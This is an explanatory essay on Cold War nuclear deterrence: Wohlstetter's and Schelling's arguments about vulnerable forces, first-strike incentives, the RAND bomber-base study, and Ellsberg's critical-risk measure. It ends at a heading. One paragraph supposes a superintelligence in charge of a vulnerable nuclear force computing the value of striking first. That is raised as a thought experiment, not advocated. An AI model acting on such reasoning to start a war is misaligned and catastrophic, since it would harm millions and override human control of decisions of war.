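# The delicate balance of terror: why vulnerable forces give rational rivals reasons to strike first

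## The question: is a balance of nuclear forces stable by itself?

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. When two hostile states can each make that threat, the arrangement is called a balance of terror. In *The Balance of Terror*, Edwards (1986) knew of no use of the phrase before June 1955, when Lester Pearson, then Canada's foreign minister, said in a speech that the balance of terror had succeeded the balance of power. Many people in the West found the arrangement reassuring because they thought that if each side could destroy the other, neither would dare to attack first.

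In 1958, two Americans disputed the idea that a balance of nuclear forces is stable by itself. Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a state with enough weapons to ruin its rival may still fail to deter it, because a surprise attack could destroy those weapons before the state used them. Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational players' expectations about each other could drive them into a war that neither wants.

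Albert Wohlstetter directed research on strategic air power at the RAND Corporation, a private nonprofit institution that carried out studies under contract to the US Air Force. RAND also issued the paper by the economist Thomas Schelling that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). From the start, the argument had supporters with a stake in it. *Foreign Affairs* printed a revised version of Wohlstetter's paper, *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), and an air-force magazine reprinted it a month later. The magazine's editor used it to criticise people who thought a small deterrent was enough and who, he complained, wanted to hold down defence spending. Such support is not evidence against the argument, but it is a reason to check the steps with some care.

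### The belief that deterrence is automatic

Wohlstetter argued against what he called the theory of automatic deterrence. According to this theory, both sides have nuclear bombs and aircraft to carry them, and no defence can stop every bomber, so whoever starts a war will lose his own cities and only a madman would start one. But the attacker will lose his cities only if the victim still has bombs after the attack and can still deliver them.

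People usually summed up the belief with a simile from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other "only at the risk of his own life". He added at once that the prospect did not make for serenity, and he went on to ask for more candour with the public, more openness with allies and a better air defence. A scorpion that risks its life may still survive, and stinging first may improve its chances. People who repeated the simile as proof of safety treated the risk of death as a certainty.

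Wohlstetter also listed Winston Churchill among the believers, but Churchill fits only in part. Speaking in the House of Commons as prime minister, Churchill (1955) forecast a condition he called saturation, in which each side could cripple the other even if one was much stronger. He thought war would then arguably become less likely, and safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". This matches the automatic balance as Wohlstetter describes it, but the same speech contains much of the objection to it. Churchill thought it conceivable that the Soviet Union, afraid of a nuclear attack before it had a deterrent of its own, might strike first with the weapons it had. He called it essential that no surprise attack should prevent immediate retaliation. He also said that deterrence did not cover lunatics or dictators in the mood of Hitler in his last bunker.

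The clearer examples are people who drew practical conclusions from the belief. The British physicist and Nobel laureate P. M. S. Blackett, whom Wohlstetter quotes, reasoned that if strategic air power had abolished global war, the West urgently needed to work out how little effort would keep it abolished. By Wohlstetter's account, the American diplomat George Kennan considered his country's concern about surprise attack an obsession. James E. King, a writer on limited war, suggested that the weapons of all-out war were the ones both sides could most easily agree to give up, since neither could expect anything but disaster from using them.

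All of this is sensible if the balance holds by itself. If it does not, Blackett's savings could create the weakness an attacker needs. King's treaty would be worse, because once such weapons were abolished, a country that hid even a few would gain what Wohlstetter thought an overwhelming advantage.

### Striking first and striking second

A first strike opens a war with an attack on the opponent's ability to hit back. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever forces survive. Counterforce attacks target the opponent's weapons and command rather than its cities. A first strike in this sense is a counterforce attack, while a second strike meant to punish can target cities and industry.

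Wohlstetter complained that Western governments confused the ability to strike first with the ability to strike second. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States sped up its own bomber and missile programmes. Those programmes might match the Soviet ability to strike first, but they did not by themselves add to deterrence, because a single old atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. To deter an attack, a force must be able to hit back after suffering one. Wohlstetter counted six obstacles it must overcome to do so, and surviving the attack is only one of them.

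A force is vulnerable if too little of it would survive a first strike to punish the attacker severely, and secure if enough would survive any first strike to make that strike a disaster for the attacker. The size of a force does not determine which kind it is. Schelling remarks that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 per cent chance of survival, since about 200 of those would also survive an attack. But the owner of the 2,000 has a reason to strike first that the owner of the safe 200 lacks, because he has 2,000 bombers to use if he goes first and only about 200 if the enemy does.

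That difference is one source of first-strike advantage, or how much better a side fares by striking first than by being struck first. First-strike stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Both depend on the two sides' forces together. Bombers that are safe from other bombers may not be safe from missiles, so a state's force can stop being secure just because the opponent has built something new.

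A government might launch a first strike for either of two reasons. In a pre-emptive attack, it strikes because it believes the other side is about to attack within hours or days, and it would hold back if it could be sure that no attack was coming. In a preventive attack, it strikes because it expects the other side to be stronger years from now, even if that rival is entirely peaceful today.

Oppenheimer's article touches on the preventive motive. He guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States in atomic weapons, and he expected that lead to offer little comfort within ten years. He also mentioned a worry that the American public, if it knew the facts, would too readily accept "what is lightheartedly called preventive war". The Soviet attack that Churchill imagined is harder to classify. Fear of an American attack would cause it, as in pre-emption, but the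 Soviet government would fear an attack sometime over several years rather than on a particular night. Vulnerable forces make either kind of attack more attractive, since any attacker would prefer a victim who cannot hit back. The reciprocal fear that Schelling studied belongs to pre-emption.

### The gunfight

Wohlstetter and Schelling both explained the danger by comparing it to a gunfight in a Western. Wohlstetter imagined that the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's retaliatory forces and society by striking first. They would then be like two gunmen facing each other in a street. The side that shot first would be unhurt, and shooting first would be its only reasonable hope of surviving, so waiting would be extraordinarily risky.

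Schelling writes about the gun, which people in the Old West called the equalizer. It let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. The survivor can say, perhaps truthfully, that he shot, in self-defence, a man who was about to shoot him in self-defence.

If each man, once hit, could live long enough to fire back with steady aim, whoever drew first would die too. The guns would be just as deadly, and the men would dislike each other just as much. But Schelling concludes that neither would gain by drawing early, and that neither would have much reason to fear that the other might try.

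Applied to states, the comparison separates two situations that people had both called a "balance of terror". In the first, either side can destroy the other; in the second, both can do so no matter who strikes first. The automatic theory is based on whether the two sides are equal, which they may be in either situation. For Schelling, the balance is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back, whether or not the two sides are equal. Two equally vulnerable forces are therefore very dangerous, while two quite unequal forces can be stable if each is secure. This means, somewhat against military instinct, that a state has cause to worry about its enemy's vulnerability as well as its own, because an enemy who fears for his weapons has a reason to use them early.

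The comparison to a gunfight can mislead, though, because gunfighters have come to fight, whereas most governments have not and may prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. Where both sides have that preference, Schelling points out, neither has any "fundamental" basis for attacking. Vulnerability gives each side a reason to strike only if the other is about to strike. The gunfight explains why it is worse to shoot second than first, but not why two people who would both rather go home would shoot at all. Wohlstetter supplied part of an answer when he listed things that could make waiting look dangerous, such as a disastrous defeat in a smaller war. Schelling looked for a spiral of fear that could lead to an attack without any outside push, but his simplest model did not contain one.

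### Attackers in their right minds

Both men assumed that the rivals were rational in a narrow sense. A rational government considers its options, judges how likely each possible result is, and picks the option with the best expected outcome, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. In Schelling's terms, it makes a conscious calculation of advantages based on an explicit and consistent set of values. Such a government can have bad values or false beliefs. If it strikes because it wrongly thinks an attack is coming, it may still be rational in this sense.

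Schelling adopted this assumption because it lets a theorist reason along with the players. He did not claim that real governments behave this way, and he warned that the results might prove "a good approximation of reality or a caricature". Elsewhere in the same book, he describes governments as made up of people with ordinary intellectual and emotional limits, whose collective procedures nobody can fully predict in a crisis.

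The argument assumes that leaders are rational in order to set aside the most familiar explanations of how such a war could begin. In those explanations, leaders misread a signal or panic, or an organisation fails and somebody far down the chain of command does something that nobody ordered. Wohlstetter took these dangers seriously and discussed mechanical accidents, the aberrations of individuals and the miscalculations of governments. But he kept them apart from his main case, which was that a rational Soviet planner might one day find surprise attack the smaller risk. His dispute with the people he criticised was only over what a sane leader would do.

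The two kinds of explanation suggest different remedies. If the cause of the instability is psychological or organisational, calmer leaders, better information and tighter procedures should cure it. If the cause is structural and lies in the forces themselves, the side that shoots second would still lose everything, even with perfectly calm and competent governments on both sides, as long as the weapons stayed where they are.

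In practice the two are hard to separate. Wohlstetter saw that some measures that protect bombers against deliberate attack, such as higher alert and wider dispersal, also raise the risk of accidental war. Secure forces help with both dangers, since a government whose weapons will survive can wait for better evidence when a radar screen shows something odd. An error or a fit of panic is therefore more likely to end in war if the forces are vulnerable. This makes the structural claim hard to test against history. A war that began with a misread radar screen would be evidence for either account, and evidence of panic in a crisis would not rule out that the basing of the bombers caused the panic.

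Theory offers a cleaner test, which Schelling set himself in 1958. He imagined players without any defects and asked whether they could still be "victims of the logic that governs their expectations of each other". For human governments this is a thought experiment. It would come closer to a practical question if rival states handed such decisions to superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy. Such systems would presumably make fewer mistakes, and there is no obvious reason why they would panic. If error and panic cause wars between nuclear rivals, this would reduce the risk. But if the danger lies in the forces themselves, a superintelligence in charge of a vulnerable force would work out the value of striking first at least as accurately as Wohlstetter did, though it might also find ways out that he missed. Better reasoning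 alone may not be enough to prevent war, and the question is what else would have to change.

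## How a force loses the power to strike back

Several years before he wrote about the balance of terror, Wohlstetter showed on paper how a large force could end up with almost nothing to strike back with. He was studying where the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew America's nuclear bombers, should keep them.

### The bomber-base study

RAND dates the start of the work to the summer of 1951, when it took up questions from the Air Staff about how effective the bombers would be under atomic attack. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force's chief of staff, asked for faster progress in 1952, and RAND finished the first phase in 1953. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), compared four ways of basing the bombers that the air force expected to have between 1956 and 1961.

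Most of the bombers would be B-47s, medium bombers that could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. The air force planned to have about 1,600, including a reconnaissance version. But the American bases were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets, so the air force planned to keep most of the bombers on about 30 fields in the United States in peacetime and move nearly all the combat-ready B-47s to about 70 overseas bases once war began. The bombers would be stationed at roughly half of these bases between missions and would stop only briefly at the rest.

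One of the four systems kept these forward bases but defended them better. Another moved them back to an intermediate distance. The other two kept the bombers in the United States and extended their range, one with tanker aircraft and the other with refueling stops at overseas airfields. Wohlstetter and colleagues gave every system the same aircraft and the same American bases, then calculated what it would cost to destroy a set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers were attacking SAC. Bases close to the Soviet Union looked best when only range was considered, but not when the Soviet attack was included.

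The bombers were in danger even before they took off. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that SAC could lose 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers in a single mass raid that aimed 120 atomic bombs at it, four for each of the 30 bases. With adequate warning the loss fell below 20 per cent, because crews could fly the aircraft away before the bombs arrived. But many of the bases were too near the edge of the planned radar network for crews to count on such warning.

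Bombers at overseas bases would seldom have time to leave. Five-sixths of the bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor and submarines could launch attacks. Better radar, more interceptors and blast shelters raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent but lowered the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 per cent. This gain depended on the Soviet Union having few bombs to use. The improved forward bases did better than the system that relied on tankers if the Soviet Union committed 30 bombs and 200 bombers, but lost that advantage if it committed 120 bombs and 400 bombers. The intermediate bases did worst, since they combined long flights with nearly the same exposure.

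Relying on tankers kept the bombers out of reach, but a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of the targets cost 3.2 times as much with refuelling in the air as on the ground. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore recommended basing the bombers in the United States and refuelling them at stops abroad. A bomber would spend only two or three hours on the ground near Soviet territory, and SAC could spread its visits over many more fields than it needed, so an attacker would probably bomb empty runways.

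Wohlstetter and colleagues conceded that they had no reliable knowledge of what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956. The loss figures therefore depend heavily on the raids they assumed. The comparison between defences depends less on those assumptions, because a planner who does not know how many bombs the enemy will have should distrust any defence that works only against a few. Getting the bombers off the base before the bombs land works against a much wider range of attacks.

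From early 1954, the air force moved away from plans to operate all its medium bombers from overseas bases and began planning for some wings to fly from the United States, stopping abroad on the way. In 1958, Wohlstetter wrote that it had recalled many bombers and now used the overseas bases chiefly for refuelling, especially after a strike. It is hard to say how much of this RAND caused, because the 1954 report attributes the revisions to the growing Soviet stockpile, and the air force already intended to operate its heavy bombers in much the way that RAND recommended.

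The remedy did not last long. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) took a first look at the intercontinental ballistic missile in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*. They judged that every defence planned or recommended for SAC in the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning, and they thought the Soviet Union might have one by the end of the decade.

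This vulnerability was not obvious at first. In a 1968 letter collected in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), Wohlstetter explained that the first people to write about the atomic bomb had thought of it as a weapon against cities, too scarce and expensive to use on smaller targets. The Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir thought a country would need about 300,000 bombs to rule out retaliation, enough to do to every square mile of the United States what had been done to Hiroshima. Bernard Brodie, later one of the best-known nuclear strategists, considered an atomic attack on launching sites in 1946 but largely dismissed it, because he thought only occupying troops could put such sites permanently out of use.

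Wohlstetter had a stake here, since he said he had introduced the distinction between striking first and striking second, and that it grew out of the base study. Still, Langmuir's figure of 300,000 was for covering a continent. The base study's figure was 120 because Wohlstetter and his colleagues had noticed that most of the force stood on 30 airfields.

### Six requirements for striking back

In 1958 Wohlstetter extended the argument from bombers to every weapon that the United States had or planned. A retaliatory force must first operate through years of peace at a cost its owner can afford, without intolerable risks of accident or false alarm. It must survive the enemy's attack, and its commanders must then be able to decide to retaliate and transmit the order. Its weapons must have the range to reach enemy territory and complete the mission, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles,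 and destroy their targets despite dispersal, shelters or evacuation.

The number of weapons a country can have is limited by the requirement that it can afford to operate them in peacetime. Each of the other requirements then reduces the share of those weapons that can destroy their targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country owns 100 bombers and 20 survive an attack. If 90 per cent of those receive the order, 90 per cent of those have the range, half of those get through the defences and 80 per cent of those destroy their targets, the force destroys six or seven targets. Buying 50 more bombers would add about three targets if the same share survived, while protecting the original 100 so that 60 survive would add about 13.

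Wohlstetter's examples show how a weapon can do well on one requirement and badly on another. Bombers kept in the air are safe from an attack on their bases, but congressional hearings in 1956 showed that Strategic Air Command's bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people believed that a third of the force was airborne at any moment. Keeping that many up would have been extremely expensive with aircraft designed for speed and range, and more armed flights would have meant more accidents. Missiles on trucks would be hard for an enemy to find, but driving them around Europe would raise grave questions for the governments whose roads they used.

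Wohlstetter thought that bombers on the ground, ready to take off at short notice and well inside a radar network, had a good chance of surviving an attack by enemy bombers. He thought they had a much worse chance against intercontinental missiles and none against missiles launched from the sea. He expected two new missiles to survive better. Minuteman used solid fuel and could sit in a dispersed shelter, and Polaris was carried by submarines, which could move and hide.

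Polaris, though, had severe communication problems. An enemy might jam long-distance signals or destroy the centres that sent them, and a submarine would not deter an enemy who was confident that the order to fire would never reach it. Bombers on patrol had the same weakness. For land-based missiles, the difficulty lay more in deciding whether to launch. A bomber can take off on a doubtful warning and turn back, but nobody could reliably recall a missile, so a government would want much clearer evidence before launching one. The decision would take even longer if two allied governments had to agree.

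Range remained a problem for most of the American force. Wohlstetter expected that into the mid-1960s most bombers, or their tankers, would need to land somewhere overseas, usually on the way home. He considered overseas bases indispensable, though some readers supposed he thought them useless. He said so in a reply to a critic, General Smith, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, and pointed out that he had discussed only one of the bases' functions.

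The United States was also about to place two types of intermediate-range missile, Thor and Jupiter, in allied countries in Europe. They could easily reach their targets from there, but they would also be within easy reach of Soviet attack. Wohlstetter estimated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against nearby bases as at intercontinental range, with missiles more than twice as accurate. The early versions of Thor and Jupiter burned liquid oxygen, which crews could not leave in the missile for long, so they would be slower to respond than a bomber on alert. According to press reports, the sites would not have bomb-resistant shelters.

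Minuteman and Polaris were at a disadvantage once in flight. Engineers had made them small so that they could be moved or hidden, but a small missile carries less equipment for confusing the defences, such as decoys, and a smaller warhead. Wohlstetter calculated that five half-megaton weapons, with an average error of two miles, might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. If the people had shelters that could withstand a blast pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the attacker would need about 60 such weapons. If the shelters were deep in rock, it might need more than a thousand.

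The requirements interact, which makes matters worse than the multiplication above suggests. If a country spends heavily to make each weapon survive, it can afford fewer weapons, and defences can stop a larger share of a small raid than of a big one. An enemy can also choose its forces to exploit whichever weakness it finds. Wohlstetter therefore argued that no single weapon would solve the problem.

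A mixture of imperfect weapons would not necessarily fail. An attacker would have to defeat bombers, buried missiles and submarines at about the same time, and a method that worked against one might give warning to another. Wohlstetter covered the weapons quickly and gave few probabilities, so his survey shows that retaliation could fail in many ways, but not how likely a whole force was to fail.

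### The arithmetic of an attack

Analysts usually start with a missile's accuracy and with how far its explosion can destroy the target. They measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius of a circle around the aim point that half of all shots will fall inside. The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. If misses scatter equally in all directions and follow the usual bell curve, the chance that one working missile destroys its target is

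P = 1 − 0.5^(r²), where r = lethal radius ÷ CEP.

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, P is 50 per cent. If the lethal radius is only half the CEP, P drops to about 16 per cent, and if it is twice the CEP, P rises to about 94 per cent. Multiplying P by the missile's reliability accounts for missiles that fail to launch or explode. The formula simplifies by assuming that an explosion destroys everything inside the lethal radius and nothing outside it.

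Accuracy affects P more than explosive power does. Doubling the lethal radius has the same effect on P as halving the CEP, but it takes a bomb eight times as powerful, because the radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. In *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling noted that an aiming error of two or three miles may hardly matter against a large city but matters a good deal against a missile sheltered deep underground. Parked aircraft are more like the city in this respect. According to the base study, one 40-kiloton bomb dropped with a CEP of 4,000 feet could be expected to destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of what stood exposed on a base. Treating the base as a single point, this implies a lethal radius of about 6,100 feet.

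If an attacker fires n missiles at each of N targets, and each missile succeeds or fails independently of the others, the expected number of survivors is

S = N × (1 − P)^n.

Wohlstetter gave an extreme example of this in his answer to the journalist Richard Rovere. Rovere had written that even if the Russians had 10,000 missiles with warheads and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would appeal only to "an insane adventurer". Wohlstetter assumed, in the Americans' favor, that the ten bombers were in ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater. He still found that each bomber had about one chance in a million of surviving.

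Wohlstetter did not print his calculation, but the missiles would not have to be very effective. Ten thousand missiles fired at ten shelters is a thousand per shelter. Each missile would need only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its shelter to reduce a bomber's chance of survival to one in a million. If each missile succeeded half the time, 20 per shelter would be enough, or 200 in all. Rovere had assumed that all ten bombs would reach their targets. His example was a deliberate exaggeration, however, and refuting it does not show that any real force was so vulnerable.

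Costs could favour the attacker too. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment for getting through defences, would cost about half a billion dollars over five years. One Soviet intercontinental missile, at perhaps 16 million dollars, might destroy the squadron if nothing else protected it. That is a ratio of about 31 to 1, which Wohlstetter reduced to "some ten for one or better" to allow for missiles that fail or miss. Assigning three missiles to each squadron gives roughly that lower ratio. Spreading the bombers over more bases helps only while another base costs the defender less than another missile costs the attacker, and Wohlstetter thought the missile would be much cheaper.

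More weapons can still help the defender, as an example from Schelling shows. He supposed that the United States needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each Soviet missile had a 50 per cent chance of destroying an American one. To reduce a force of 200 missiles to 100, the attacker needs one shot at each, or about 200. Against 400, one shot each would leave 200, so it needs two shots each, or about 800. Against 800, it needs three shots each, or about 2,400. Each time the defender doubles its force, the attacker must fire one more missile at every target, including the original ones.

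These totals leave an average of 100 survivors, but the attacker wants fewer than 100. If it fired 200 missiles at 200 targets, it would have slightly less than an even chance of achieving that. To be about 97 per cent sure, it would need roughly 255 missiles.

Schelling's result also depends on two assumptions he made for illustration. The first, as he noted, is that the attacker cannot see which targets it has already destroyed. If it could check after each salvo, it would waste no missiles on destroyed targets. The second is the figure of 50 per cent. The table gives the approximate number of missiles the attacker needs when either assumption changes.

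| Defender's missiles | Schelling's case: 50 per cent, no view of results | 50 per cent, attacker sees results between salvos | 90 per cent, one salvo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 110 |
| 400 | 800 | 600 | 330 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 1,400 | 780 |

If the attacker can see the results of its shots, it never needs more than twice as many missiles as the defender has. If its missiles are 90 per cent effective, it needs fewer than the defender has, even when the defender has 800. Larger numbers still make the attacker's job harder in every column, but they protect the defender much less if the attacker's missiles are accurate and reliable. Schelling said his model was too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. He used it to show that cutting numbers does not always make a balance safer, because a small hidden stock of extra missiles matters more when both sides have few.

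The same arithmetic lay behind Wohlstetter's disagreement with the French general Pierre Gallois, who believed that a small country could protect itself with a small nuclear force. Gallois imagined 400 underground launching sites and estimated that an attacker would need between 5,000 and 25,000 missiles to destroy them, which he thought more or less impossible. If each missile had Schelling's 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, 2,000 missiles would leave only about a dozen sites. Gallois must have assumed either much stronger shelters or much worse missiles, and Wohlstetter complained that he had not stated his assumptions. The American columnist Joseph Alsop had made a cruder mistake when he argued that the Soviet Union would have to attack at least 400 SAC bases in the NATO countries. Wohlstetter said this number was more than ten times too high.

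### The missiles the Soviet Union had

The formulas do not give the number of missiles an attacker has. In 1958 Wohlstetter expected a vast increase in the weight of attack the Soviet Union could deliver with little warning, and he thought the United States might be unable to deter a Soviet attack at critical moments in the 1960s. Politicians, including Senator John F. Kennedy, soon warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles in the early 1960s.

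The missile gap never appeared. In June 1961 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, with better satellite photographs, they lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 and expected no marked increase in the following months. According to later histories, only about four were ready for use. That October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

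If the 30 home bases in the base study were attacked without warning by missiles that worked half the time, 100 missiles would leave about three bases intact, but 25 would leave 17 or 18. Soviet bombers and submarines might have added to the damage, but by 1961 SAC kept part of its force ready to take off within minutes, so destroying a base would not have destroyed all its bombers. A Soviet planner with 25 launchers could not have expected to escape retaliation.

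Blackett had made a similar objection in the magazine *Encounter* in 1961, before the new figures came out. He argued that the American analysts made a successful surprise attack look much easier than it would look to anyone responsible for ordering one, and that the balance was fairly stable in practice. In his 1956 book he had wrongly thought it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, and Wohlstetter pointed out in 1958 that this mistake invalidated his calculations. But Blackett was nearer the truth about the Soviet forces of 1961. Fred Kaplan later complained in his history of the nuclear strategists, *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), that RAND's analysts had reasoned from what Soviet forces might be able to do and had come to treat the worst case as a likely one.

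Wohlstetter's defenders can reply that he was writing about vulnerability, not missile counts, as he said at the time. In notes on Kennedy's speeches from about 1960, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint, he called the missile gap a misleading idea because it compared the two forces as they stood before an attack. He wrote that protecting the force had been a problem before long-range missiles existed and would remain one after the United States caught up, though the word "gap" suggested otherwise.

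This is a good reply to those who read the 1958 paper as a claim that the Soviet Union had more missiles. But Wohlstetter did rely on a forecast of how many missiles an attacker could fire at each target, because a force's vulnerability depends partly on that number. In the same notes he linked some of America's defence troubles to the faster growth of the Soviet missile force, and said that the government's programme for the 1960s was not enough to assure deterrence. He overestimated the danger for at least the first years of the decade. We cannot tell whether he was wrong about the later years, because by the time the Soviet Union had many missiles, the United States had put many of its own in underground shelters and submarines.

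Wohlstetter's reasoning also applies to the Soviet side. If American planners had known the location of 25 Soviet launchers and fired four missiles at each, with a 50 per cent chance of success per missile, one or two launchers would have survived. In 1961 the Soviet missile force was more vulnerable than the American one, so the Soviet government had more reason to worry about a surprise attack on its missiles. Wohlstetter had warned that missiles based close to the Soviet Union would suggest an intention to attack, and might provoke a war, if they could strike first but could not survive to retaliate.

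In the 1970s Brodie, who had been Wohlstetter's colleague at RAND, published an objection that would hold even if every estimate of Soviet missiles had been right. He did not accept that the balance had ever been delicate, mainly because people are deeply reluctant to take monumental risks. A leader whose advisers promise that only two or three enemy bases will survive has to consider that the advisers may be wrong, and that even two or three bases could destroy several of his cities.

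Wohlstetter had anticipated part of this. He wrote that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and that it might risk heavy losses again if waiting looked more dangerous. Calculating a country's likely losses from striking cannot settle this disagreement, because its government also has to judge what will happen if it waits.

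## When striking first looks better than waiting

Wohlstetter wrote that "deterrence is a matter of comparative risks." He thought it made little sense to ask how likely a general nuclear war was without saying what else the Soviet government might be facing.

He named three circumstances in which attacking could look less risky to the Soviet Union than waiting. It might be suffering a disastrous defeat in a war on its periphery. It might be losing key satellite states, with a danger that revolt would spread, possibly to Russia itself. Or it might fear an American attack. A defeat or a revolt makes peace itself worse, while a government that fears attack can be content with peace and still doubt that it will last. The fear of attack is easier to put into numbers.

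### The critical probability

Suppose a government must choose between striking now and waiting. If it strikes first, it suffers a loss L1 from the enemy's surviving forces. If it waits and the enemy strikes, it suffers a larger loss L2. If it waits and the enemy does not strike, it loses nothing. Call the chance of an enemy attack q, and treat it as fixed for now, although it would depend on what the enemy expects this government to do.

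Striking costs L1. Waiting costs L2 with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is q × L2. Striking is therefore the better choice when

q × L2 > L1, or q > L1 ÷ L2.

The ratio L1/L2 is the critical probability, the chance of being attacked above which striking first is the better choice.

If a country would lose 20 million people by striking first and 100 million by being struck first, its critical probability, the chance of enemy attack above which striking first means fewer expected deaths, is 0.2. If its government puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent, it should wait, because waiting means 10 million expected deaths and striking means 20 million. At 30 per cent, waiting means 30 million expected deaths, so it should strike. If the enemy then protects its weapons, so that the country would lose 95 million people by striking first, the critical probability rises to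 0.95. The government should now wait at 30 per cent, and even at 90 per cent.

Nobody in this example wants a war. The government with a critical probability of 0.2 prefers peace, in which it loses nothing, to even its most successful possible attack. Yet it should strike if it puts the chance of being attacked at 25 per cent, even though, if that estimate is right, there is a 75 per cent chance that it is starting a war that would not otherwise have happened.

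L1 depends on how much of the enemy's force survives, so a country that shelters its missiles or sends them to sea raises its rival's critical probability but barely changes its own. A government can therefore spend money to make its rival less likely to strike out of fear, but its own temptation to strike depends largely on how well the rival has protected its own weapons.

The rule leaves out the possibility that a government that strikes because it expects an attack will find the enemy's missiles already on their way. Suppose striking leads to 20 million deaths if the enemy was going to wait, but 60 million if the enemy was about to launch. The expected number of deaths from striking is then 20 million plus q times 40 million, and the critical probability rises from 0.2 to one third. The risk of being slightly too late makes pre-emption less attractive but does not remove the temptation.

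The period q covers also matters. If a government can wait an hour and decide again, it needs to know the chance of an attack in the next hour. A 20 per cent chance spread over ten years is no reason to strike tonight. A crisis is dangerous partly because much of the chance is concentrated in a few days. The longer period matters if the opportunity to strike is about to disappear, for instance because the enemy will soon move its missiles into shelters. The government then has to weigh the limited losses it would suffer by striking now against years of risk, which is the reasoning behind a preventive attack.

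### Ellsberg's critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave the rule a more general form. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), he set out the Soviet choice between "Strike" and "Wait" and described his approach as partly an attempt to formalise what Wohlstetter had written. He gave each outcome a number, called a utility, which measures how much a government values that outcome when choosing between gambles. An outcome with a utility of −100 need not involve five times as many deaths as one with a utility of −20.

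The critical risk, in Ellsberg's terms, is the probability of an American attack at which the Soviet government would be indifferent between striking and waiting:

critical risk = (peace − striking first) ÷ (peace − being struck first).

With peace at 0, striking first at −20 and being struck first at −100, this gives a critical risk of 20/100, or 0.2, as before. But the value of peace can now vary, and Wohlstetter's first two circumstances, a lost war abroad and an uprising, can lower it. If it falls to −10, the critical risk falls to 10/90, or about 0.11. If it falls to −20, the critical risk is zero. Below −20, the government prefers to strike even if it is certain that nobody will attack it.

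Secure forces help here as well. If striking first is worth −95, lowering the value of peace to −20 reduces the critical risk only from 0.95 to about 0.94. Peace would have to become almost as bad as nuclear war before the government had a reason to attack.

Ellsberg proposed a second measure of how reliable deterrence is, the gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking. At a 10 per cent chance of attack, the gap is 10 points in the first example and 85 in the second. He wanted a large gap for three reasons: American estimates of Soviet preferences might be wrong, the situation might change, and Soviet leaders might act on impulse or lose control of their subordinates. When an attack looks much worse to Soviet leaders than waiting, it takes a larger error in the estimates or a larger change in the situation to bring one about, and they are likely to take more care over accidents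 and false alarms.

He used his scheme to test the plan to put intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Many people judged such plans only by whether they increased Soviet losses from a Soviet first strike. By that standard the plan was a slight improvement, since a few of the missiles might survive. But the missiles would also make an American first strike much more destructive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union would lose 50 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, and that the missiles raise these losses to 51 and 130. The critical risk then drops from 0.5 to 0.39, so the Soviet government would be readier to strike first even though it would lose slightly more by doing so. The missiles would also make striking first more attractive to the United States, and the Soviet government would probably notice this.

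Ellsberg preferred measures that protected the retaliatory force without adding much to its power to strike first, such as Polaris submarines, bombers kept in the air, and missiles in shelters or on vehicles. If these measures made striking first as bad as being struck first, the critical risk would reach 1, and even a government certain of being attacked would gain nothing by striking first.

Measures to protect the population are harder to judge. Shelters that prevented the same proportion of deaths whether the country struck first or was attacked first would leave the ratio of losses unchanged. If they instead saved 15 million people in either case, losses of 20 and 100 million would become 5 and 85 million, and the critical probability would fall from 0.2 to about 0.06. The country would lose fewer people in any war, but a lower probability of enemy attack would be enough to make striking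 first look better than waiting.

Ellsberg called his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions". He complained that policy-makers rejected such frameworks as too simple and then relied on cruder ones that they never stated.

### Turning a missile exchange into an index

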